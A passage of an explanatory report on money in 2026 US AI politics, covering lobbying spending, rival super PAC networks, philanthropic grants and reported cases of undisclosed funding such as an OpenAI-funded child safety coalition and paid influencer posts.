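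Company totals also include lobbying on issues other than AI. Meta, Google, Microsoft and Amazon lobby on trade and taxes as well, while most of OpenAI's and Anthropic's lobbying concerns AI in some way. The second-quarter figures below come from The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026).

| Organisation | January–March 2026 | April–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $7.1 million | $5.99 million |
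| Amazon | about $4.4 million | $4.36 million |
| Google | about $2.9 million | $3.57 million |
| Microsoft | about $2.4 million | $2.69 million |
| Anthropic | $1.6 million | $1.97 million |
| Nvidia | $1.3 million | $1.25 million |
| OpenAI | $1.0 million | $1.2 million |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | about $0.1 million (quarterly average for 2025) | not available |

The first-quarter sums for Amazon, Google and Microsoft are calculated from the changes that The Next Web reports. The others come from Tech Oversight (2026), a group critical of large technology companies. Its figure for Google's parent, Alphabet, is higher, at $4.1 million.

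The last row is the least certain. Longterm Wiki's *Center for AI Safety Action Fund* gives about $420,000 for 2025, adding $310,000 of in-house lobbying to $110,000 for the firm Michael Best, but the wiki's automated check could not confirm the sum. The total may be too high, since an organisation's in-house figure should already include its payments to outside firms. Either way, Anthropic spent more in each of the first two quarters of 2026 than the Action Fund spent in all of 2025. The row understates the combined spending of groups that lobby for AI safeguards, because the Action Fund is only one of them.

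Third-quarter totals also differ. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), from the watchdog Project On Government Oversight, puts the combined spending of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million for July to September, 22 percent more than in the previous quarter. 24 Orë's *Nvidia, Anthropic dhe OpenAI shënojnë tremujorin rekord të lobimit në Uashington* (2026), in the Albanian press, gives nearly $6 million. POGO's figures also imply about $6.1 million for the second quarter, while the three companies' totals in the table add up to $4.4 million. The same double counting may explain these gaps, if POGO added the reports of outside lobbying firms to the companies' own. Both counts show that spending rose sharply.

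Meta remained the biggest spender on lobbying among the large technology companies, at $5.9 million in the third quarter, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). Spending by OpenAI and Anthropic is growing faster, from a much lower base. Anthropic spent more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). But OpenAI and Anthropic together spent only $3.17 million in the second quarter, about a sixth of what the eight largest defence contractors spent.

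Anthropic's second-quarter lobbying covered export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards. Its lobbyists met members of both chambers of Congress and officials at the White House and the Commerce Department. Nvidia, which sells the chips that export controls restrict, also lobbies on those controls but has very different interests. Readers could not see this difference from the two companies' reports alone, because lobbyists do not have to state on the form which outcome a client wants.

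Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability". The election filings contradict his claim. The lobbying totals partly support it, although they include Anthropic's lobbying on safety standards.

### Leading the Future

Leading the Future, a super PAC launched in August 2025, supports light regulation of AI and a single national rulebook that would override state laws. In *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, a Bellingcat investigation, Koltai (2026) found from FEC filings that the super PAC's network had received $125 million. The money came from OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and its founders. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*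 that the founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, gave $25 million each.

Leading the Future passes most of its money to other groups. When Koltai checked, it had paid out about $52 million, including $20 million to Think Big, a super PAC aimed at Democratic voters, and $20 million to American Mission, which is aimed at Republicans. In advertisements that did not mention AI, Think Big praised a Utah Democrat for having "fought back against MAGA", Donald Trump's movement, and American Mission called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior".

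The public can use FEC filings to trace Think Big's money through Leading the Future to the Brockmans and Andreessen Horowitz. This takes two searches on the FEC website. Few viewers of Think Big's ads will do them, though a reporter can in minutes.

The filings do not show money from OpenAI itself. The Brockmans gave as individuals, and OpenAI has said it is staying out of the midterms. "Funded by OpenAI's president and by its investors" is therefore accurate, but "funded by OpenAI" goes further than the filings. A smaller gift raises a similar question about its source. An entity called Perplex AI gave Leading the Future $100,000, according to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*. Perplexity, an AI search company, is a government contractor, and contractors may not spend on federal elections.

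The network's published totals do not appear to add up. Stan reports that Leading the Future ended the campaign with just over $20 million, but if it raised $125 million and paid out $52 million, it should have had about $73 million left. The figures come from different dates and may cover different committees. The gap of about $50 million is therefore a reason to check the filings before quoting any of the totals as final, but it isn't evidence of hidden spending.

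### Public First and its unnamed donors

Public First, which launched a few months after Leading the Future to counter it, supports stronger safeguards. Its central organisation, Public First Action, is a 501(c)(4) group, so its donors can stay private, and it funds three super PACs. Koltai found that Public First Action had given $15.4 million to Jobs and Democracy, which supports Democrats, $7.9 million to Defending Our Values, which supports Republicans, and $1 million to the bipartisan Public First PAC. The FEC's website lists Public First Action as the donor of this $24.3 million but doesn't show who funded Public First Action.

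The filings name people who gave to the super PACs directly. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), an analysis for The Intercept. Public First PAC raised about $3.4 million in the second quarter, much of it from Anthropic's executives and staff, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Other named donors include Jan Leike and Peter Lofgren of Anthropic, and Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, who gave $500,000.

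Anthropic has made two gifts of $20 million each to the 501(c)(4) group Public First Action. The first came early in 2026. At the end of June, a person familiar with the matter said there had been no second gift, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). On 22 July, Reuters reported a second $20 million gift. Koltai, citing Anthropic's announcement, gives the total as $40 million. Many articles from the first half of the year describe Anthropic as a $20 million donor, which is now out of date.

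Anthropic's gifts to Public First Action come with the condition that the group not spend them on elections. According to Transformer, the terms of the first gift bar the group from using it to "influence federal elections". If Public First Action kept to the condition, all of the $24.3 million came from other donors.

The condition matters less than it seems to because money is interchangeable. $40 million that pays for polling, staff and issue advertising frees other donors' money for the super PACs. The law also limits how much election work a 501(c)(4) group may do, and the more the group spends on other things, the more it may spend on elections. The company's gifts may therefore have made the election spending easier without paying for any of it. Anthropic also set up a conventional political action committee, AnthroPAC, in April, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets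 Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026). Employees can voluntarily give it up to $5,000 each a year, and it may give directly to candidates.

Anthropic disclosed its gifts voluntarily. The law did not require Public First Action to name the company, and the group has named no other donor. At the end of June, the group said it had raised $80 million. Anthropic had given only $20 million of that, so as much as $60 million came from donors the public cannot identify. The unidentified amount would be smaller if the total included gifts made directly to the super PACs.

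Transformer, which covers AI policy, criticised this arrangement when the sum passed to super PACs was still about $5.5 million. It pointed out that Public First Action lists "Accountability and Transparency" as its top policy issue and asks AI companies to be more open, but keeps its own donors secret. Transformer also noted that Leading the Future, the group's main opponent, named all its donors.

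The replies contained little information. Public First Action declined to discuss its donors as a matter of policy. Its spokesperson, Anthony Rivera-Rodriguez, said the group was working to amplify public support for safeguards in an election that opponents of regulation were trying to buy. Cohen said the use of a 501(c)(4) "seems pretty standard". The practice is common, but it can still leave voters uninformed. The sum that Transformer objected to has since more than quadrupled.

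The best defence of the anonymous donors is that someone who works at an AI company, or hopes to, might fear for their career if their name appeared beside a gift to a campaign for regulation. Nobody at Public First Action offered this defence to Transformer. The fear is plausible for someone giving a few thousand dollars, but less plausible for gifts large enough to total $24.3 million. Anthropic's staff, who have the most obvious reason to worry about how the industry sees them, gave under their own names.

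### What the networks spent, and where

The two networks had spent at least $44 million on 40 candidates by the end of June, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026). Sledge's analysis of FEC records puts their spending on primaries at $50.7 million. They spent $21.3 million of that, or 42 percent, on one candidate, Alex Bores, a New York state assembly member and co-author of the state's RAISE Act on AI safety. Bores was running in the Democratic primary for a Manhattan House seat.

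Bores's supporters spent more than his opponents. Stan reports that Public First spent about $15 million for him and Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him. Together, this is about $23 million, somewhat above Sledge's total, possibly because Stan used later filings. Bores lost in June to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result is weak evidence of what voters thought of regulation. Transformer reports that a government accountability group had raised concerns about possible illegal coordination between Bores's campaign and another super PAC, DREAM NYC.

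After the primary, the spending slowed. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. The final figure must be higher, because the South Carolina Senate race alone accounts for 6 percent of the final total. Two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the Republican candidate, Darline Graham, who lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews.

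According to a tracker run by the writer Molly White and cited by Stan, AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, counts $250 million for the crypto and AI industries together. Of that, $170 million was crypto money, which leaves about $80 million for AI, close to the tracker's figure. Subtracting Sledge's $50.7 million from the $79 million does not give general election spending, because the two counts may not cover the same committees. Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, nearly half of it in South Carolina and most of the rest on safe seats. The committees' post-election reports were due on 3 December and may change these figures slightly.

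A super PAC that backs favourites in safe seats can claim a high success rate without changing any result. White describes this as a deliberate strategy of the crypto super PACs, on which Leading the Future modelled itself. Competitive races are therefore a better test of what AI money achieved, but the filings can't settle the question because they record what a committee spent, not whether the spending changed any votes.

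The Campaign Legal Center's total of over $180 million measures contributions and should not be quoted as election spending. It counts gifts to super PACs and dark money groups from OpenAI, Anthropic, Sam Altman, Brockman, Andreessen and Horowitz, among others. The comparable spending figure after the election is less than half as much. Anthropic's $40 million probably accounts for a large part of the difference, if the Campaign Legal Center included both gifts, and Leading the Future still had money in the bank.

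The groups reported the figure of more than $200 million raised that CNBC published. It is close to the sum of Leading the Future's $125 million and Public First Action's $80 million, but only Leading the Future's figure can be checked against public filings.

### Payments to new Delaware companies

Super PACs must report not only their donors but also whom they pay and for what, which lets outsiders see who made an advertisement and whether a campaign's own consultants were involved. Leading the Future is much less open about its spending than about its donors. It routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes The Intercept's findings.

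Delaware does not publish the owners of companies registered there. If a committee reports a payment to a Delaware company formed a few months earlier, the form is complete, but it may not show which firms did the work or who profited. A watchdog alleges that this practice violates the FEC's disclosure rules. Leading the Future did not respond to The Intercept's request for comment.

There may be an innocent explanation, since political consultants often set up a new company for each client, sometimes to stop rivals from seeing which firms they use. The allegation would be stronger if the companies did no work and existed only to pass the money on. The FEC could find out by asking for their contracts and bank records, but it had no quorum for almost the whole campaign, so it could not authorise an investigation.

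### Meta's committees and the state races

Meta pledged "tens of millions of dollars" in 2025 to two super PACs, Meta California and the American Technology Excellence Project, according to Issue One (2025). Both focus on state politics, and state legislatures have passed most of the AI laws that companies object to.

That makes Meta's spending easy to overlook. The $79 million total covers House and Senate seats, so it leaves out what Meta's committees spent on candidates for state legislatures. Super PACs active in state races generally report to state agencies, each with its own forms and deadlines, so anyone totaling the spending has to collect reports state by state. Unlike the Brockmans' gifts, this money comes from the company itself, and one committee's name makes that clear. Counting Meta's pledge would make the industry's total larger than it appears in federal filings, but a pledge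 isn't a payment and shouldn't be added to the sums that committees actually spent.

### Philanthropic grants

Much of the money behind AI safety work is given as grants to think tanks, universities and advocacy groups, most of them 501(c)(3) charities, and never passes through an election committee or a lobbying firm. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of this kind, publishes a searchable list of its grants with the recipient, purpose, date and amount. The list includes three well-known grants made under its former name, Open Philanthropy: $30 million for OpenAI in 2017, $55 million in 2019 to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, and $5.16 million for the Center for AI Safety in 2022.

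Those three grants total about $90 million, and they show why a single figure for "AI safety funding" would be misleading. OpenAI was a nonprofit research laboratory in 2017, and its president now funds the network that opposes the safety groups. The Georgetown centre studies semiconductors and Chinese technology policy as well as AI risk. Only the third grant went to an organisation that most people would call an AI safety group, and much of that money supports technical research. A total limited to lobbying and public campaigns would be much smaller than one covering every AI-related grant.

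Other funders vary in how much they publish. Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn gives to AI safety groups through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which also lists its grants. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, disclosed a 2021 cryptocurrency gift, then worth about $665 million, from Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin. The gift was more than five times everything Leading the Future has raised, but it was meant to last for many years, and the institute spends it on much besides advocacy.

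Tax returns are a second source, but they become available more slowly. Private foundations must list their grants, and a charity's return lists its grants of more than $5,000 to American organisations. Readers can therefore trace philanthropic money through the giver's return but not through the recipient's, because the public version omits the recipient's donors.

A company's direct gift to a think tank leaves no equivalent public record, because company tax returns are private. If Coefficient Giving and an AI company each gave a charity $1 million, only Coefficient Giving's gift would be likely to appear in a public document. Philanthropic funders must disclose more about their grants than companies must, and Coefficient Giving discloses more than the law requires.

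Grant records still don't show who recommended some grants or what the funders have invested in. When money moves through a donor-advised fund, an account at a larger charity from which the donor recommends grants, the charity's return lists the grant but not the account holder who recommended it. Coefficient Giving's main funders are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz and Tallinn both invested in Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, but their grant lists don't show that either man had a financial interest in an AI company. Readers are told to look for such interests when the funder is Andreessen Horowitz.

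### The two networks by one measure

How the sides compare depends heavily on what is counted. Anthropic falls with industry in lobbying totals but with the advocates of regulation in election filings. Counting grants favours the philanthropies. One way to treat both election networks alike is to count the money that reached their super PACs and split it by whether FEC filings name the original donor.

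| | Leading the Future network | Public First network |
|---|---|---|
| Money received by the super PACs | $125 million | At least $27.7 million |
| From donors whom the filings name | Practically all | At least $3.4 million |
| From a 501(c)(4) group with unnamed donors | None known | $24.3 million |
| Linked 501(c)(4) group | Build American AI | Public First Action |

Public First PAC had paid out $4.4 million by the time Koltai checked, and only $1 million of that had come from Public First Action, so at least $3.4 million came from elsewhere. Any direct gifts to the other two super PACs would add to that figure.

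Leading the Future's network is at least four times as large as Public First's if both sets of figures are complete, and almost all its donors are on record. Up to 88 percent of the money in Public First's super PACs comes from people whom voters could not identify. The industry-funded side has been more open about election money, the reverse of what the two sides' positions on transparency would suggest. The gap in size looks smaller when measured by spending, since Leading the Future raised far more than it spent and Public First outspent it in the race that both cared about most.

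Issue campaigns lack the donor disclosure that comes with election money. Build American AI, a 501(c)(4) group that has paid influencers, receives money from Leading the Future. According to Transformer, the group almost certainly has other donors, whom it does not name. A third group, Innovation Council Action, supports the Trump administration's approach to AI and also keeps its donors private. Taylor Budowich, a longtime Trump adviser, leads it, and Transformer expected it to set up its own super PAC.

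The three groups' 2026 tax returns will become public months after the election and will not name donors, but any of the groups could publish its list of large donors now.

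## Hidden funding in AI advocacy that reporters uncovered

Public filings contain only what the law requires people to report, which often excludes paid influencer posts, draft bills and the sponsors of a new coalition. The public usually learns about these when someone who received an offer, an email or a document talks to a reporter.

Four investigations since 2023 have exposed hidden funding or influence in AI policy. The San Francisco Standard found that OpenAI was paying for a child safety coalition and that the coalition's partner groups did not know. Wired found that a group tied to the super PAC Leading the Future was paying lifestyle influencers. Politico reported that a philanthropy was funding AI fellows in congressional offices, and three years later it published a bill that Anthropic had been circulating privately in Congress.

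Other outlets retold most of these as stories about secrecy, a word that can cover very different conduct. A funder is concealed when someone withholds its name from people who would expect to be told. A funder can also be public but not prominent, so the people most affected are unlikely to come across the name. An association, such as a shared board member, does not show that anyone paid for or directed anything.

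| Case | Who paid | Who did not know, and what | Did it break a rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition, 2026 | OpenAI | Groups asked to endorse the coalition's aims did not know that OpenAI funded it | Probably not |
| Influencer posts, 2026 | Build American AI, which Leading the Future funds | Viewers did not know that anyone had paid for the posts | Probably no federal rule, but possibly the platforms' own |
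| Draft federal AI bill, 2026 | Anthropic, through its own staff | The public, including AI safety groups, did not know the wording | No |
| Horizon fellowships, 2023 | Open Philanthropy, through the Horizon Institute | Some people who dealt with congressional offices probably did not know who paid the fellows | No known breach |

### OpenAI and the child safety coalition

OpenAI's support for the policy was public from the start. KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot* reports that in 2025 OpenAI's lobbyists opposed a California bill on children's use of AI, co-sponsored by the child advocacy group Common Sense Media. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that October. The two organisations then drew up competing ballot measures. On 9 January 2026 Common Sense Media (2026) announced that they had merged them as the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. The act would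 ban advertising aimed at children, require companies to use technology to identify them, and stop chatbots from simulating romance with them.

OpenAI was much less open about its role in the organisation that campaigned for the Act. The fullest retelling of the Standard's investigation is on the blog of Mysterium VPN, a privacy software company. According to that account, three OpenAI lawyers formed a political committee on 8 January, the day before the joint announcement. In February the sponsors put the ballot measure on hold and turned to the state legislature. The coalition launched publicly on 17 March and asked child safety groups to endorse a list of policy priorities.

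The Standard described the Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition as "entirely funded" by OpenAI, but the coalition did not mention the company in its outreach messages or on its website, according to Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI*. A nonprofit leader whom the Standard did not name described "a very grimy feeling" on learning of OpenAI's funding and called the emails "pretty misleading". At least two groups withdrew, according to Wikiwand's copy of the Wikipedia article *Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition*. Mysterium VPN puts the coalition's membership at fourteen.

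The Standard called the priorities "vague but fairly uncontroversial", so a group could have agreed with all of them and still regretted signing. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, EPIC (2026), which opposed the ballot measure, counted at least seven families who had sued OpenAI over teenage suicides and psychiatric hospitalisations, and argued that the measure would limit families' ability to sue. A child safety group would have wanted to know that OpenAI was paying for the campaign before lending its name to it.

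Evidence also suggests that OpenAI was not trying to hide its role from everyone. The Wall Street Journal had reported its $10 million pledge in January, and a coalition flyer named the company in fine print, according to Mysterium VPN. EPIC and its allies addressed their protest letter to OpenAI, so groups that followed California's AI politics closely knew who was behind the measure. *OpenAI Joins Coalition to Help Keep Kids Safe When Using Artificial Intelligence*, a page from Santa Clara University's Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, records a local television report that the company was "joining forces" with the coalition. Even that wording was misleading, because it made OpenAI sound like one supporter of an existing group.

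Futurism calls the coalition a front group. The label is fair from the perspective of the people who got the emails, because the coalition looked independent and the message didn't mention that OpenAI had created it. It is less fair to the campaign as a whole, because a reporter or a sceptical charity could have found the link in an afternoon. Still, the organisers knew whom they were asking for help and could have named OpenAI in one line.

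OpenAI did not answer Gizmodo's request for comment. In January, its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, had defended the partnership with Common Sense Media on the record. The company has also argued about child safety under its own name, as in a letter to Newsom about SB 1119, a later California bill.

The coalition may not have broken any rule. California requires ballot measure committees to report their donors and name the largest ones on their advertisements, which might explain the fine print on the flyer. But an email asking a charity to endorse priorities is probably not an advertisement, and by March the campaign had moved from the ballot to the legislature. The people harmed were those who gave their endorsement without knowing a fact they needed, and campaign finance law does little to protect endorsers.

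### Influencers paid to praise American AI

Build American AI is the nonprofit arm of Leading the Future, the largest AI super PAC network. In May 2026, Wired reported that the nonprofit was paying social media influencers, reportedly $5,000 a video. The influencers were to promote American AI and discuss how China's progress could threaten American jobs, data privacy and national security, according to IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*.

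The campaign sought out creators with "left-of-center" audiences and "left-leaning female lifestyle and family" content, according to *The Influence Machine*, a Substack essay that draws on Wired's reporting. One post ended, "In the AI innovation race, I'm Team USA!!!" It looked like a lifestyle creator's personal opinion, with no sign that it was paid for.

The network's message was public. When it launched, Fortune (2025) reported that it would run digital advertisements and oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". But the creators' posts hid the funding behind that message. People who follow a creator for recipes or parenting advice have no reason to look up a political committee, and many would probably have been wary of the same message from a group funded by technology investors. That makes this the clearest case of concealment among the four.

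When Wired reporter Taylor Lorenz asked Build American AI for comment, a Republican operative replied. *The Influence Machine* treats this as revealing, given the campaign's chosen audience. The reply shows little about the group's politics, since Leading the Future works with both parties, but it does suggest that the group came from outside the audience it was trying to persuade.

The campaign probably broke no federal rule. The Federal Trade Commission requires influencers to disclose paid product endorsements, which could include a post recommending a particular chatbot. Its rules concern commerce, so they probably don't cover a post saying that the United States should win the AI race, and no federal election rule requires a label on such a post. The creators may have broken the platforms' terms, since TikTok and Instagram require labels on paid posts and TikTok bans paid political content,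 but the platforms decide whether to enforce those terms.

Later filings won't supply the missing details. Leading the Future's FEC reports show money going to Build American AI but not how the nonprofit spent it. The nonprofit's tax return, available many months later, must list its five highest-paid contractors, which could include a marketing agency but would not include a creator who got $5,000.

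If the posts had been labeled, careful viewers would have learned the truth, but the experiments with sponsored blog posts suggest that the labels might not have weakened the message.

### Anthropic's confidential draft bill

Anthropic kept the text of its draft AI safety bill private, but the case involved no hidden money. The company's own staff circulated the draft, and it reports its lobbying spending every quarter. Politico obtained the text and published it on 16 October 2026, citing three anonymous sources, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

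The draft would let the government block an AI model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block the model. Independent evaluators would check the models, and AI companies could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result. The draft would also override some state laws on AI safety.

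Safety advocates compared Anthropic's draft bill unfavourably with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill introduced in July. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, pointed out that evaluators could certify themselves under Anthropic's draft, while the FRONTIER Act would license them. The draft would also require the court to consider how blocking a model might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, objected that it did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. Hashim found some of the draft's provisions better than the FRONTIER Act's, including those on company security.

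Anthropic's account of the draft changed over seven weeks. A spokesperson first told Politico that the bill "represents the proposals outlined in Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework", which the company had promoted openly since June. Days later its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said Anthropic had translated those ideas into a bill and shared it with a few congressional offices because policymakers wanted to see them in that form. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his reply at length. Cimino promised to revise the language on state laws "to better match the intentions" of the framework. On 7 December the chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that he had not read the document, that his team had gone beyond its task, and that the language on state laws was too broad, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says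 Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*.

Cimino's promise is the best reason to treat the case as more than routine lobbying. By Anthropic's own account, the private draft did not match its public position. Readers of the framework would have thought Anthropic wanted to leave the states more power than the draft would have left them.

Critics saw the draft as self-protection. Over the summer the government had used export controls to shut down two of Anthropic's most advanced models, so the company had its own reasons to want courts involved. Cimino said the power to halt a model is substantial and needs a guard against abuse. Both explanations can be true, and the motives matter less than the text, which people could judge for themselves once they had it.

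No rule required Anthropic to publish the draft. Lobbying reports don't include the text that a lobbyist gives to a congressional office, and companies, unions and charities of all kinds offer Congress draft text. California discloses a little more, since legislative analyses there customarily name the organisations that sponsor a bill. The public knew from this practice that the Center for AI Safety Action Fund had co-sponsored SB 1047, a 2024 bill on AI safety.

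Anthropic responded quickly to the publication, telling lawmakers by 20 October that it would rewrite the part on state laws and calling the wording "not precise enough", according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). Cimino also said it was probably time to re-evaluate the risk thresholds, which he said came directly from California law. He conceded less on the role of the courts. It is unknown whether the draft would have influenced a real bill, because Politico did not report which lawmakers had received it or whether any planned to introduce it.

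### The Horizon fellowships

The Horizon Institute for Public Service is a nonprofit that trains people with technical expertise and helps place them for one or two years in Senate offices, congressional committees, federal departments and think tanks. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows through Horizon, including some in congressional offices that were negotiating AI legislation. Politico also tied the network to an effort to focus lawmakers on the risk that AI could cause human extinction, a focus that many people in AI policy considered a distraction from present harms.

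The funding was not hidden the way the influencer payments were. Open Philanthropy published its grants. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?*, a profile from Horizon's first year or so, names Open Philanthropy as the initial funder. Horizon announced on social media that its 2023 fellows were starting work. Lazzaro (2023) therefore went too far in writing in Fortune's *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence".

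But the information was not prominent either. Colleagues in the office presumably knew that a philanthropy was paying a Senate staff member's salary, though most outsiders did not. A lobbyist or constituent who met the staff member to discuss AI would not have thought to check.

The more serious criticism was about conflicts of interest, which publishing the grants does not resolve. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight argued that fellows should not work on policies in which their funder has an interest, and described the AI industry as inserting its staffers into Congress, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Open Philanthropy was not an AI company, though its main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, had invested in one, Anthropic.

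Horizon has said that it is nonpartisan and does not use its fellows to pursue particular policies. Its defenders can add that Congress has few technical experts, and that outside bodies such as the American Association for the Advancement of Science have supported congressional fellows since the 1970s. Although that precedent shows that outside support for fellows is normal, it does not show that a funder with strong views about AI should pay people who help write AI law.

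Politico showed where the fellows worked and who paid them, but not that any office took a position it would not otherwise have taken. Showing that would require comparing offices that hosted fellows with similar offices that did not, or at least finding a provision that a fellow had pushed through. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a recommendation to donors, says that every fellow who completed the programme stayed in policy or public service. Supporters could reasonably cite this as a success, and critics as lasting influence.

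### How retelling turned links into secrets

Within days of Politico's 2023 story, outlets on the left and right had retold it with different villains. The Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative outlet, described Open Philanthropy as a "left-wing billionaire-backed" organisation building a vast network. TYT (2023), a left-wing online show, described a "billionaire-backed network" and dwelt on Moskovitz's past as a co-founder of Facebook. Both covered the same grants, but each emphasised the part of the funder's identity that its audience was most likely to distrust, which is one way accurate information about funding can mislead.

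The Washington Examiner article went further by linking several facts about Jason Matheny, the head of the RAND Corporation, a large think tank. He had once sat on Horizon's advisory board and had been called a luminary of effective altruism, the movement that uses evidence and cost-effectiveness to choose causes. In October 2023, he had told colleagues that RAND's analyses "informed new export controls" and a coming White House action. Even if true, these facts don't show that Horizon or its funder shaped the export controls. An advisory board seat is weak evidence of control, and governments ask RAND for analysis on many subjects. Matheny's remark is good evidence that RAND had influence, as think tanks aim to.

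Critics of industry also treat people connected to a company as the company itself. Tech Oversight Project's press release *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (2026) denounced the influencer campaign as the work of a network funded by those three companies. That is accurate for Andreessen Horowitz, but the OpenAI link is a personal gift from Brockman, and the Palantir link is its co-founder Joe Lonsdale.

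Gizmodo's account of the child safety coalition has a similar weakness. It notes that the Act would require companies to check users' ages and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also heads a company that provides age verification. Readers may want to know about this overlap, but Gizmodo offers no evidence that it influenced OpenAI's support for the Act. OpenAI also had a more obvious motive, since Common Sense Media was threatening to put a stronger measure to voters.

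IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Pledged $10 Million in Secret Funding* wrongly calls the pledge secret in its headline, although the article itself credits the Wall Street Journal with reporting it in January. But the groups that received the emails still did not know who was funding the coalition, so the complaint about concealment is valid.

Some news organisations would look biased if judged only by their financial ties. Axel Springer, which owns Politico, and Condé Nast, which owns Wired, signed deals in 2023 and 2024 to license their articles to OpenAI. Transformer, where Hashim criticised Anthropic's bill, belongs to the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which has taken money from Open Philanthropy. Readers should know about these ties, but the ties alone would have predicted the coverage badly. Wired exposed a campaign linked to OpenAI's president, and Transformer criticised Anthropic even though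 Open Philanthropy's main donor had invested in the company.

### What reporters find and what they miss

Reporting is good at showing what one organisation told another, because emails, flyers, posts and draft bills record what people received and tax returns don't. Reporters also put the allegation to the payer and publish the answer or note that there was none. Reporting is faster than filings, too. Politico's readers saw Anthropic's draft while Congress was still negotiating, and the lobbying report for that quarter will not contain the text.

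Gizmodo, Futurism, IBTimes UK and Mysterium VPN all covered the OpenAI coalition, but they relied on the Standard for the central finding that partner groups had not known who was paying. Their four articles therefore add little evidence beyond the Standard's investigation. The January press release and the state's campaign records are better checks because they come from the organisations themselves.

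Reporters also depend on people who want to talk. A charity that felt misled had a reason to call the Standard, and somebody who disliked Anthropic's draft had a reason to pass it on. When an arrangement satisfies everyone, no one has such a reason to talk. Like anonymous donors, some sources also insist on not being named. The nonprofit leader in the Standard's story and the three people in Politico's all spoke anonymously, probably because they feared repercussions.

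Surprise also affects which stories get published. *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) describes a company "long seen as the safety-promoting frontier lab" on the defensive. A similar draft from a trade association known for opposing regulation would have attracted much less interest, and an editor might not have run the story. Secrecy is likewise more newsworthy in a philanthropy that describes itself as transparent. The exposures are therefore weak evidence of which companies or funders are most secretive, and a count of scandals on each side would mostly measure how far each had fallen short of its reputation.

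A single reporter's interest can also skew coverage. Politico followed its Horizon story with several more on the same philanthropic network in late 2023. The network was a legitimate subject, but technology companies were lobbying Congress on AI at the same time, with far more registered lobbyists. Their lobbying was less exciting to report because it was already in a public database. Someone who learned about AI advocacy only from that autumn's investigations could easily have concluded that philanthropists dominated it.

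The biggest gap in this reporting is probably direct company gifts to think tanks, which also do not appear in filings. None of the four investigations concerned such a gift. The company and the think tank usually want the relationship to continue, and readers of the resulting paper do not know there is anything to ask about. These gifts may rarely come with improper conditions, or the people involved may have had no reason to call a reporter.

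## Accusations of foreign influence and demands for donor records in the AI debate

Since 2025, congressional committees, prosecutors and parties to lawsuits have all sought records about groups that criticise AI companies or oppose their projects. Unlike reporters, who can only ask who pays for a campaign, they can demand the records. Some of these demands may be justified, because foreign governments do interfere covertly in other countries' debates. But the governments of Russia, Hungary and Georgia gave much the same reason for their laws on foreign-funded groups. Those laws did the most damage where officials treated foreign money as proof of foreign control, and where listed groups faced penalties unrelated to disclosure.

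### Neville Roy Singham and the data centre protests

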